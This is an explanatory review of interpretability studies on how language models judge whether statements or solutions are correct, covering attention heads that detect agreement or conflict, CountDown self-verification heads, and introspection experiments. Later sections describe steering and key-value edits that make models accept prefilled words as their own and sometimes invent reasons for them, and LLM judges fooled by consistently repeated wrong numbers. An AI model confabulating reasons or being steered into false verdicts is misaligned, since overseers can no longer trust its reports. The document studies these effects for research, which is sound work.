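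The "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" features both received strong input from features at "banana", including some for bananas and some for nouns in general. The strongest inputs varied a little between the prompts, but not in a way that could explain the opposite results. The same features were active at "banana" in both prompts, so only the size of their contributions could vary.

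However, different heads carried the information in each prompt. The concordance heads carried it from "banana" to the "plausible properties" feature in the yellow prompt, and the discordance heads carried it to the "discordant statements" feature in the red prompt.

QK attributions then showed why different heads attended to "banana" in each case. The query came from the colour token and the key from "banana". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the pair "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Each set of heads, when it attended to "banana", wrote a different feature at the colour token to represent the result. It is still unclear exactly what the OV circuits take as input.

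The weights of these heads provide some evidence, independent of the two prompts, that the heads detect agreement and conflict. Interactions between features through $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. The heads' eigenvalues, which researchers can compute without a sparse autoencoder, are skewed in the same directions. Neither result shows which properties the heads compare.

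### Flipping the answer

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the yellow prompt, but only in the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads. Moderate steering was enough to make the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

This is good evidence that the attention of these heads can determine the answer, because the rest of the model still received the original representation of yellow at the colour token. Together with the attribution results, it meets both conditions for checking a property, since attention depends on the relation and later layers use the difference. But the experiment added the red feature and removed the yellow one at the same time, so it does not separate their effects.

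In further interventions, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Scaling can make a head's output stronger than normal, so this does not imply that the model usually relies on one head. Testing whether these heads are necessary would require switching them off and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

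Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest this is because "more things have to go right" for an answer to count as correct. Each concordance head might check a different aspect of a statement, with the model answering "Yes" only if every aspect passes, while a single active discordance head might be enough for "No". They compare this with a person who rejects 24×4 = 1023331 without multiplying, because the number is far too large and odd.

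This is a conjecture, and there are simpler explanations. The model may have been more confident in its "No" about red than in its "Yes" about yellow, in which case flipping the "No" would take a stronger intervention. The discordance heads may also write larger vectors. Statements that are right in some respects and wrong in others could test the conjecture. On the prompt 18+5=33, for example, a concordance head that checks the last digit should attend and one that checks the size should not.

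### Checking a sum

The second pair of prompts asks whether 18+5=23 and whether 18+6=23. Haiku answers "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Kamath and colleagues looked at attention from "23" to the second number in the sum. They found that the same concordance heads attended more when the sum was correct, and the same discordance heads attended more when it was wrong.

On the query side, the important features at "23" were for numbers separated by an interval of 5. They interacted with a feature for "5" or "6" on the key side. The signs of the contributions follow the same pattern as in the banana prompts:

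| Query feature | Key feature | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | "banana" | raises | lowers |
| "red" | "banana" | lowers | raises |
| "numbers separated by an interval of 5" | "5" | raises | lowers |
| "numbers separated by an interval of 5" | "6" | lowers | raises |

This is the best evidence in the study that the heads are not specific to one kind of fact, since colours and intervals between numbers have little in common. It is weaker than the banana evidence in one respect, because Kamath and colleagues describe interventions only on the banana prompts.

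Here too, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computes the answer, 23 or 24, and then compares it with the stated 23. They think it uses its ability to recognise sequences that go up in fives to determine that the second number should be 5. They take this as further support that models use different mechanisms to compute answers and to validate them, which earlier work on consistency heads in open models had also suggested.

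Validating and computing are less distinct than they sound, because some earlier component must have combined 18 with 23, by subtraction or a memorised equivalent, to produce the interval feature at "23".

It is unclear how far this method of checking extends. It makes sense for a model to have a feature for lists that go up in fives, since they are common in ordinary text, but lists that go up in 47s are rare, so Haiku might need another method to check 18+47=65.

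### What the absence of a computed answer can show

It is hard to conclude from a feature graph that a model does *not* compute something. The first problem is reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues represent whatever their features miss as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In a test with 10 million features, known features accounted for about 80% of the input to the most important nodes. That figure is for transcoders, and the sparse autoencoders in the Haiku study have their own errors. In the same study, error nodes hid how a "correct answer" feature arose in a multiple-choice question.

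*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work in which removing the residual stream errors, which the features don't capture, severely disrupted the model. A representation of "24" could be in these errors and still affect the answer.

The features may also divide up a concept in an unhelpful way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that covered some of the contexts. The result of a sum could likewise be spread over many narrow features, none of which a researcher would label "the sum is 24".

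In a 2025 review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point to evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition do not recover the helix, and instead show features that resemble entries in a lookup table. These graphs used transcoders, but sparse autoencoders may break up such a structure in a similar way.

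We can also expect the computed answer to exist somewhere in the model, because a language model is already predicting the next token at the equals sign, and one that can add will usually predict the correct sum. Similarly, it will probably predict "yellow" just before the stated colour of the banana. This leaves open whether the check uses these predictions.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests concordance heads as a "natural candidate" for a related comparison in newer Claude models. The query would represent a word in the model's own reply, and the key would represent the word it had been about to produce. The paper presents this as speculation, and its experiments did not trace any heads. If Haiku made this kind of comparison in the sum prompts, the heads would attend from "23" to the equals sign, not to the second number.

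The banana result is similarly ambiguous. If earlier layers had already added "yellow" to the vector at "banana", the model would still have computed the colour, but not as a separate step the researchers could recognise.

The safest reading is that Haiku judges these statements at least partly by comparing their parts directly. To show that the computed answer plays no role, researchers would have to locate it in the model, for example with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), then change it and find that the verdict stays the same.

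### How far the finding extends

Two pairs of prompts are limited evidence of what these heads can check. Kamath and colleagues did not count the properties the heads respond to, and they call their conclusion preliminary. Both relations are also very familiar. It is not known whether the same heads would respond to a wrong date, a contradiction between two paragraphs or an invalid step in an argument.

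The heads are named for what they do on these prompts. Kamath and colleagues do not generally expect a head to have only one role across a wider range of text. In 2026, Luger and colleagues examined several other Haiku heads on ordinary text, but the four they describe in detail do not include the concordance or discordance heads. It is therefore unknown how often these heads attend because of agreement or conflict, and how often for some unrelated reason.

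Haiku is also a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the interventions. When Hanna and colleagues wrote their part of the 2025 review, nobody had reproduced the attention method on an open model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that uses methods from the OpenMOSS research group to trace query and key features in Qwen3-1.7B. The following month, Luger and colleagues released a viewer for the heads of Google's Gemma 3 1B. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of concordance or discordance heads in another model.

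The closest parallel in an open model is a set of antonym heads in GPT-2. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies a version of GPT-2 that was trained further to make its attention sparse. It finds heads that turn a representation of "large" into one of "small", and the query features of one such head include features for large quantities and for contrast. Kamath and colleagues had found something similar in Haiku, using a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit". When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model predicted synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand". The GPT-2 result suggests that feature-level explanations of attention carry over to open models. However, antonym heads supply the next word and do not assess a statement, so they are not evidence that heads perform checks.

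Heads that respond to agreement between texts also exist in another type of model. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) examines models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. When the passage is relevant, some of their heads focus on a few specific words, including identical words and words with related meanings. The nature of these matches was hard to determine more precisely. Relevance is also a looser relation than correctness, because a relevant passage can still be false.

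Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a signal of incorrectness in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had a small set of heads whose outputs differed between true and false statements. A head's output can change because its attention changes or because the content it reads changes. In Gemma-2-2B, attention barely differed between right and wrong cases, so the heads there seem to pass on a result computed in earlier layers. In Haiku, by contrast, the change in attention is the result of the comparison.

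The two findings are compatible because Pandey measured what heads write at the last token of the prompt, whereas Haiku's comparison happens earlier, at the stated colour or number. If Gemma-2-2B had heads that work like Haiku's at those earlier positions, Pandey's measurement would have missed them.

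## Patching in small open models: heads that compare digits

The consistency heads that Kamath and colleagues cite as a precedent come from *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which studies how four small open models detect mistakes in simple addition and why they so often fail. The paper identifies heads that compare two written numbers and shows that replacing the attention of a few of these heads can change a model's verdict.

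### Prompts with an error in one of two places

The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a word problem, a short solution and an unfinished sentence, "The above reasoning is", which the model completes with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In a typical example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives the equation 5+8=13 and then a final answer of 13 apples. Every problem adds two single-digit numbers, and all results, right or wrong, lie between 10 and 19.

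The researchers put a wrong number either in the equation or in the final answer. They wrote eight templates with different wording and, for each type of error, generated 6,000 pairs of prompts per template. One prompt in each pair has the error and the other has none.

The "clean" prompts are the ones that contain errors, because patching studies call a prompt clean if it produces the behaviour of interest, which here is the answer "invalid". The "corrupt" prompts are free of errors.

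### Edge attribution patching

Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to find a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. Each connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position, so patching them one at a time would take far too long. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

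1. Run the model on the faulty prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the error-free prompt, save those activations too, and measure $P$, the difference between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid".
3. Work backwards through the second run to find the gradient, which is the rate at which $P$ would change with each activation $z$.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the two saved activations:

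$$\text{score} = \left|\,(z_{\text{faulty}} - z_{\text{error-free}})\cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\,\right|$$

5. Keep the 100 edges with the highest scores, then add 20 at a time until the circuit alone reproduces between 99% and 101% of the full model's score difference. The usual name for this percentage is faithfulness.

The researchers used 5,000 pairs per template for the scores and the other 1,000 to choose the size of the circuit.

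The fourth step assumes that $P$ changes in proportion to the activation, which is a poor approximation for a head that switches between attending and not attending. In the invented banana example, the weight on "banana" falls by 0.90, from 0.95 to 0.05, when the score difference goes from 3 to −3, but an estimate from the gradient at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.27. The method may therefore underestimate the importance of the edges that feed the queries and keys of the heads that perform a check. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a linear approximation and that their circuits may be incomplete.

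### One circuit for both types of error

For each model and template, about 100 to 900 edges were enough, less than 0.1% of the total. To find a circuit that worked for all the templates, the researchers kept only the edges that recurred. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this left 245 edges for errors in the equation and 53 for errors in the final answer.

The reported overlap between these two circuits is 0.92, because 49 of the 53 edges in the smaller circuit are also in the larger one. Those 49 edges are only 20% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. They had a faithfulness of 79% on errors in the equation and 83% on errors in the final answer, so they account for most of the model's behavior on both kinds of error. In Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, 20 shared edges had a faithfulness of only about 47%.

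In all four models, most of the important edges were in the middle layers at the position of the final answer. A smaller group in higher layers, mostly between feed-forward blocks, connected the last token of the prompt to the output.

### Heads that attend when digits agree

To see what the heads in these circuits do, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the heads' attention over 5,000 prompts of each kind. The clearest example is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. This model receives 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". When the final answer matches the result in the equation, the head attends strongly between the first digits of the two numbers and between their second digits. When one number is wrong, it attends between the first digits only. Every result and final answer begins with 1, so the error is always in the second digit.

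The researchers call these consistency heads and found several in each model. Llama-3.2-3B does not split numbers into digits, so its heads must compare whole numbers. All the models also have heads with the opposite pattern, which attend strongly to numbers that differ. The two kinds resemble the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To compare digits, a QK circuit only needs to check whether the query and the key contain the same feature, which is the simplest test it can perform. A general-purpose head that attends to earlier copies of the current token would produce the same attention pattern, so averages over arithmetic prompts cannot show whether consistency heads are specialised for checking.

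### When both numbers are wrong

In the prompts described so far, the two numbers agree whenever the solution is right and differ whenever it is wrong, so a model could judge every prompt correctly by comparing the two numbers, without doing arithmetic. To separate agreement from correctness, the researchers put the same error in both places: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

| Equation | Final answer | Is the solution right? | Attention between second digits |
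|---|---|---|---|
| 5+8=13 | 13 | yes | high |
| 5+8=16 | 13 | no | low |
| 5+8=13 | 16 | no | low |
| 5+8=16 | 16 | no | high |

The consistency head responds to the last case as it does to a correct solution, and the models usually accept it. In the following table, a pair counts as correct only if the model judges both the faulty and the error-free prompt correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%.

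| Model | Error in equation | Error in final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scores highest on single errors and lowest on consistent ones, so its near-perfect results on single errors probably depend little on arithmetic. Phi-3-Mini catches a fair number of consistent errors, so it must have some other source of information.

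These heads check whether two written numbers agree, without using the operands. When Haiku judges 18+5=23, its heads instead compare an interval with an operand, so the outcome depends on whether the sum is true. That kind of comparison could detect the error in 5+8=16. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because Haiku's contained the result only once, so its heads had no second copy to compare.

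### Replacing the heads' attention

If consistency heads cause these mistakes, changing their attention should correct them. The researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on prompts with a consistent error, but gave six heads in layers 12 and 13 the attention pattern from a prompt with an error only in the equation. Accuracy improved markedly, but not when they patched six randomly chosen heads instead. Patching two to six heads in each of the other models gave similar results.

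The patch replaced only the attention weights. The vectors at the attended positions still came from the prompt with two wrong numbers, so the verdict changed because of how much the heads read from each position. Together with the attention averages, this result shows that the heads meet both conditions for checking a property.

However, the researchers also multiplied the patched weights by 3.1 in this model and by up to 3.4 in the others, so the patched heads wrote much larger vectors than usual. The experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but not that they do so at their normal strength. Applying the same multiplier to the heads' original attention would help to separate the effect of the patch from that of the multiplier. The control is also a little weak because none of the six random heads is in layers 12 or 13, where other heads would have made a stricter comparison.

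### The correct sum appears after the check

All four models predict the sum with 100% accuracy when the prompt stops at the equals sign. To find out why the models don't use this sum, Bertolazzi and colleagues repeated the circuit search on pairs of unfinished equations, such as "5+8=" and "3+9=". The circuits for computing the sum were mainly in the higher layers.

They also trained linear probes to predict the correct sum from the residual stream of prompts with consistent errors. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. A head in layer 12 can read only what earlier layers have written, so the sum isn't yet available when the consistency heads compare the numbers. The model has 28 layers, so a later check is possible. For example, a head in layer 25 could read a sum that layer 22 had produced, but the model apparently did not learn to make much use of this.

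To make the sum available earlier, the last experiment added the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is predicting the next token, so its upper layers probably represent the correct "3" even when the text goes on to give a "6". The patch would then make the "3" available to the consistency heads. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much.

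This is good evidence that the model could detect these errors if it had the sum in time, but weaker evidence that lateness explains why all four models fail. The same kind of intervention helped Llama-3.2-3B only modestly. Probes on Phi-3-Mini found the sum in the middle layers with some accuracy, which fits that model's better score on consistent errors. But probes also had moderate accuracy there on Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which has the worst score.

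Another limitation is that the circuit search used only pairs the model had judged correctly, which excludes about 40% of the pairs for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits can reproduce a model's successes but miss its mistakes. On a task where GPT-2 Small must pick the right name, the tested circuits matched the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Adding back omitted attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised one circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14% to 75%. This objection applies less to Bertolazzi and colleagues' work than to most, because they used their account of the heads to predict a specific mistake and then confirmed it. Their circuits may still lack the components behind other mistakes.

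### Evidence from larger models

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest extending the work to larger models, other operations and other kinds of reasoning. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment in a larger model, but several studies are relevant to parts of it.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) supports the claim that models compute sums late. The study trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, another small model, to predict the first digit of the correct sum in three-digit addition. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy only in the deeper layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Other probes could recover both operands' digits by layer 5, so if the sum probes were doing the addition themselves, they would probably have succeeded earlier.

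Studies of models that grade text suggest that verdicts form around the middle of a model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that across 41 such models, patching the residual stream first flipped the verdict at a median of 58% of the model's depth. *Beyond Scores* (2026) examines models that rate summaries and reports that a narrow band of heads in layers 10 and 11 of one 32-layer model determined the rating. Some of these heads pushed the rating towards the one given to a summary with an inserted error, and others pushed it away. These results are consistent with a check in the middle layers, but they do not establish that the models work out the right answer after that check.

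Larger and more recent models also give too much weight to agreement. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested three judge models on 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, edited in several ways. Changing one number in the middle of a solution had almost no effect on whether the judges accepted it. Two judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, usually rejected a wrong final answer, but accepted it more often when the same wrong number replaced the right one throughout the reasoning. This last edit closely resembles the test with 16 apples.

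However, the cause may be different. These judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so they can compute a result, write it down and then read it from the first layer onwards. A sum computed too late in the layers therefore cannot fully explain their mistakes. The study measured only behaviour, so it is not evidence that the judges have consistency heads.

Other work suggests that models also make checks that go beyond matching. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own answers to factual questions, where there is usually no second copy of the answer to compare. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Activations at the line break just after the answer predicted its rejections better than its stated confidence or token probabilities did. When the researchers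 corrupted the information about the answer, patching these activations back in restored the model's ability to detect errors. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer partly independently of the process that produced it. In this case, the separation helps the model find its mistakes.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3+4=6 into the written reasoning of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the reasoning never corrected the mistake. The correct value must therefore have reached the answer by some route other than the written conclusion. Recovering the right answer is a different task from judging a solution, and the study did not trace which heads were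 responsible.

Adding layer 22 activations to layer 1 may not help on longer problems. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) studied nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probes could often detect from a model's activations that its solution was wrong. They usually worked best in the upper layers, although in Phi-3.5-mini the best layer was the eighth. Four attempts to use this signal to improve the reasoning helped little or did harm. In one, blending in activations from a correct solution cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to zero. These failures do not contradict the earlier result, because repairing a solution with many steps is much harder than supplying one missing number for a yes-or-no verdict.

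### Logic and code

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise wrong steps from properties of Llama 3.1 8B's attribution graphs, such as how many features were active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.92 on arithmetic expressions, 0.76 on Boolean logic and 0.70 on word problems. They transferred poorly between tasks. The arithmetic classifier scored 0.57 on word problems, and the word-problem classifier scored 0.46 on logic. Errors in different kinds of reasoning therefore seem to look different inside the model, so a mechanism found in single-digit addition may not apply elsewhere. The study concerns how errors arise while a model computes, and does not test how a model validates a finished solution.

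*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) searched Gemma-2-2b for features that predict whether its programs will pass their tests. The best feature for incorrect code responded to anomalies such as null values, and the best one for correct code responded to formatting. Both are surface properties, as digit agreement is, and both features scored only about 0.6 on the same scale. The paper measured them at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so they predict success and cannot be checks of a finished program.

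## Experiments on models that check their own output

The addition experiments used solutions the researchers wrote. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model that checks its own attempts as it writes them. Switching off three attention heads was enough to stop it recognising a correct answer.

### A task with the answer in the prompt

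In the CountDown task, the model must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. The model tries combinations such as 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and marks each one "not 28", until it finds 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "this works".

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They gave one reward for reaching the target and another for laying out the reasoning in the required format. This kind of training often makes a model's output less varied, which helped here because the trained model always wrote its attempts in the same form.

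The design makes the check unusually easy to locate. The target is at a known position in the prompt, so a head that compares an attempt with the target has to attend to that position. The model writes down each result before judging it, so it only has to check whether two written numbers are the same. Since every verdict begins with "this" or "not", the researchers could collect more than 300,000 labelled examples from matching positions.

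The check does not test whether the arithmetic is right. In one of the paper's transcripts, the target is 46 and the model tries 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but it miscalculates the result as 113 and marks the attempt "not 46". The verdict depends on the number the model wrote, as it does for the consistency heads in the addition experiments.

### Working back from the verdict

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether an attempt had succeeded, using the residual stream just after the model wrote the result. Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. Adding the probe's "success" direction to the later layers could make the model write that it had found the answer when it had reached 52 instead of 46, though the paper gives only a few examples.

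They then used the probes to search the feed-forward blocks. The output of each block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_j m_j(x)\, v_j, \qquad m_j(x) = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

Each unit $j$ has three learned vectors. Two of them, $g_j$ and $u_j$, set its activation $m_j$, and the unit adds the third, $v_j$, to the residual stream in proportion to $m_j$. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero when its input is strongly negative. In every layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors $v_j$ most similar to the probe's direction for success and the 50 most similar to its direction for failure.

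Comparing these vectors with the model's vocabulary shows which words they promote. Some of the success vectors promote "yes", "exactly" and "correctly", and some of the failure vectors promote words for "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese. Most of the vectors with a clear meaning are in the second half of the model.

The search for heads started with their attention patterns. When the model had just written a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target in the prompt. All but one are at or before layer 22 of 36.

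The paper calls these heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, "previous-token heads". Other researchers usually use the term for heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one, such as the first-layer head in the induction mechanism.

To link the two ends, Lee and colleagues scored each of the 33 heads by how strongly its OV weights could drive the success vectors:

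$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\!\left(g_i W_{OV}^{h}\right) \cdot \left(u_i W_{OV}^{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over $N$ success units. Each entry of the product $g_i W_{OV}^h$ measures how much the corresponding entry of the vector at the attended position would push on $g_i$ after passing through the head. The product with $u_i$ measures this for the other half of the unit. A head scores highly if the same entries push both halves in the direction that activates the unit.

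The score uses only weights, so it doesn't account for what the target position contains, how the heads interact or what the layers in between do. It shows which heads are well placed to activate the success vectors, but not whether they do.

### Switching off the heads

For the causal test, Lee and colleagues took 300 problems that the model had solved and marked correctly. They let it write 100 tokens and disabled chosen components whenever it was about to give a verdict. They counted an intervention as successful if the model found the solution but failed to recognise it.

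When the researchers disabled all 33 heads, the model almost always rejected correct attempts and kept searching. They then disabled heads one by one in order of score and found that disabling just heads 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17 had this effect. Layer 17 is a little before the middle of the model, as are layers 12 and 13 of the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which contain its consistency heads.

Zeroing the success vectors in the second half of the model had a weaker effect. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but the model usually still accepted the answer. Removing the failure vectors as well had a stronger effect, because inactive failure units can also promote success. $\sigma$ is slightly negative for many negative inputs, so a failure unit that should be inactive can have a small negative activation. It then adds its vector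 in reverse, and the reverse of a failure vector often promotes words for success.

Turning off the three heads reduced the activations of most of the leading success units to around zero or below. The heads therefore act on these units, but they must also affect the verdict by other routes, since removing the units does much less damage than turning off the heads.

The count of three heads depends on how the heads are ranked. With 50 success units in the score instead of 200, it took 15 heads to disable the check completely, and with 300 it took 12. Ranking the heads only by their attention to the target gave a set of eight. Head 14 in layer 17 is the only head that appears in every set the paper lists. Lee and colleagues therefore call the three heads a critical component of the check and do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

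It is also uncertain whether the comparison takes place in the attention scores. These heads may attend to the target only when it matches the number just written, as the paper's definition suggests, or they may copy the target after every attempt, and the feed-forward blocks may then make the comparison. The researchers selected the heads by their attention after correct attempts and do not report how much the heads attend to the target after wrong ones. Disabling a head removes both its attention and the content it copies, so the ablation would give the same result in either case. Replacing only the attention weights, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did with the consistency heads, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

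The test used only solved problems, so every failure is a solved problem that the model rejects. Without the heads, the model defaults to "not", as expected if a match produces a signal and the model rejects an attempt when that signal is missing. These results therefore don't require a separate set of heads for mismatches.

### The base model and a larger reasoning model

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the original Qwen2.5-3B, before reinforcement learning, with five worked examples in the prompt. Disabling the 33 heads again stopped nearly all correct verdicts, counting partial successes, in which the model first rejected a correct attempt and then reversed that verdict. Disabling only the three heads in layer 17 was less effective. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a check the model already had and concentrated it in fewer heads.

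The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model from early 2025, is much less clear-cut. The worked examples made the prompt longer and spread attention more thinly, so the researchers lowered the threshold from 10% to 5%. Of the model's 1,920 heads, 552 met the lower threshold. A smaller set of 351, selected by ranking those heads by score, worked better than all 552.

Even so, most successes were partial. For example, the model would mark 68 − 11 + 5 as wrong when the target was 62, then write "Wait" and correct itself. Choosing heads with the original 10% threshold gave full success in only 0.4% of cases and partial success in 25%. A threshold of 2.5% often made the model abandon the expected format.

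The 351 heads are 18% of the model's heads, so the check is hardly localised. The larger model may have several ways to compare a result with the target, or it may repeat the comparison after writing a verdict that conflicts with the numbers. Either way, the small number of heads involved in the CountDown model may be largely due to its narrow training.

### Checking against the context or against stored knowledge

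Lee and colleagues call the CountDown check "context-based verification", because the standard for a correct answer is in the prompt. They contrast it with "prior-based verification", in which the model has to rely on what it learned in training. They speculate that similar directions represent the result of the check in both cases, but they did not test this.

The earlier experiments also divide into checks against the context and checks against stored knowledge. Consistency heads check against the context by comparing two written numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's concordance heads also attend from one word in the prompt to another, but its judgment that bananas are yellow depends on stored knowledge. A knowledge-based check needs a stored association, such as the one between "yellow" and "banana", and not just a match between similar items in the context.

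Success at one kind of check is therefore weak evidence about the other. A head that works by attending to an earlier copy of "28" has no such copy to use when a model produces a date from memory.

### Comparing an answer with what the model was about to say

A model could also check its output against its own earlier activations. Many systems let users write the beginning of the assistant's reply, called a prefill. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can recognise that they didn't write such text. He asked the model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about the word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically says that it was an accident.

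Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added a concept vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence. This vector was the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. The model now accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the prefill did not have this effect. The model's judgment therefore depends partly on activations from before the reply.

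Lindsey proposes concordance heads only for this experiment. They would compare the actual reply with the intended one, but Lindsey did not test this hypothesis. For a different experiment, in which the model must notice a concept injected into its activations, Lindsey suggests some form of anomaly detection. In Opus 4.1, the first ability was most sensitive to injections slightly over halfway through the model and the second to injections about two thirds of the way through, so the two probably rely on different mechanisms.

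The closest test of the idea so far used Llama-3.1-70B. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". The model answered and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as it generates text, so that later positions can read them. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values at the user's words with those from the paired prompt, so the stored intention either matched or contradicted the answer.

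In all eight subject areas, a mismatched intention could make the model report a prefill when there was none. In five of those areas, the model had reliably noticed real prefills, reporting them with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. A matching intention lowered that probability to 0.16 in one area and to below 0.01 in the other four.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete. Attention heads must carry this effect, because later positions can read the stored keys and values only through attention. The model had already processed the answer with the original intention in place, so the comparison that decided the verdict must have happened later. A concordance head could still make that comparison, but some earlier component would first have to move information about the answer to a position after the answer.

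Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced keys and values together and did not identify particular heads, so the experiment doesn't show that attention scores perform the comparison. The heads may attend more or less depending on whether the answer fits the intention, or they may copy the intention regardless, and later layers make the comparison.

The same paper rules out the simpler explanation that the change affects the verdict through surprise or confidence. Llama also represents how surprising each incoming token is, and this affects how confident its next prediction is. When the researchers kept only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and confidence, the verdict stayed the same. The rest of the change had the full effect.

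Models may also rely on cues that have little to do with intentions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and Africa (2026) prefilled models' responses with answers that contradicted the models' stable preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these prefills, with no false alarms. Whether models called a prefill foreign depended mainly on its style. Conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A head that compared only the intended and actual content would miss the stylistic cue.

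### Noticing an injected concept

In the injected-concept experiments, nothing in the text reveals the injection. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and reported none in 100 trials without an injection. Later mechanistic studies used open models, and their findings differ on how much attention heads contribute.

Part of the disagreement comes from the question the models had to answer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that injections in Llama-3.1-8B raised the score for "yes" whatever the question. At one of the strongest settings, the margin for "yes" rose by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought and by 3.22 when it was unrelated, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no such increase, so the problem may not affect larger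 models.

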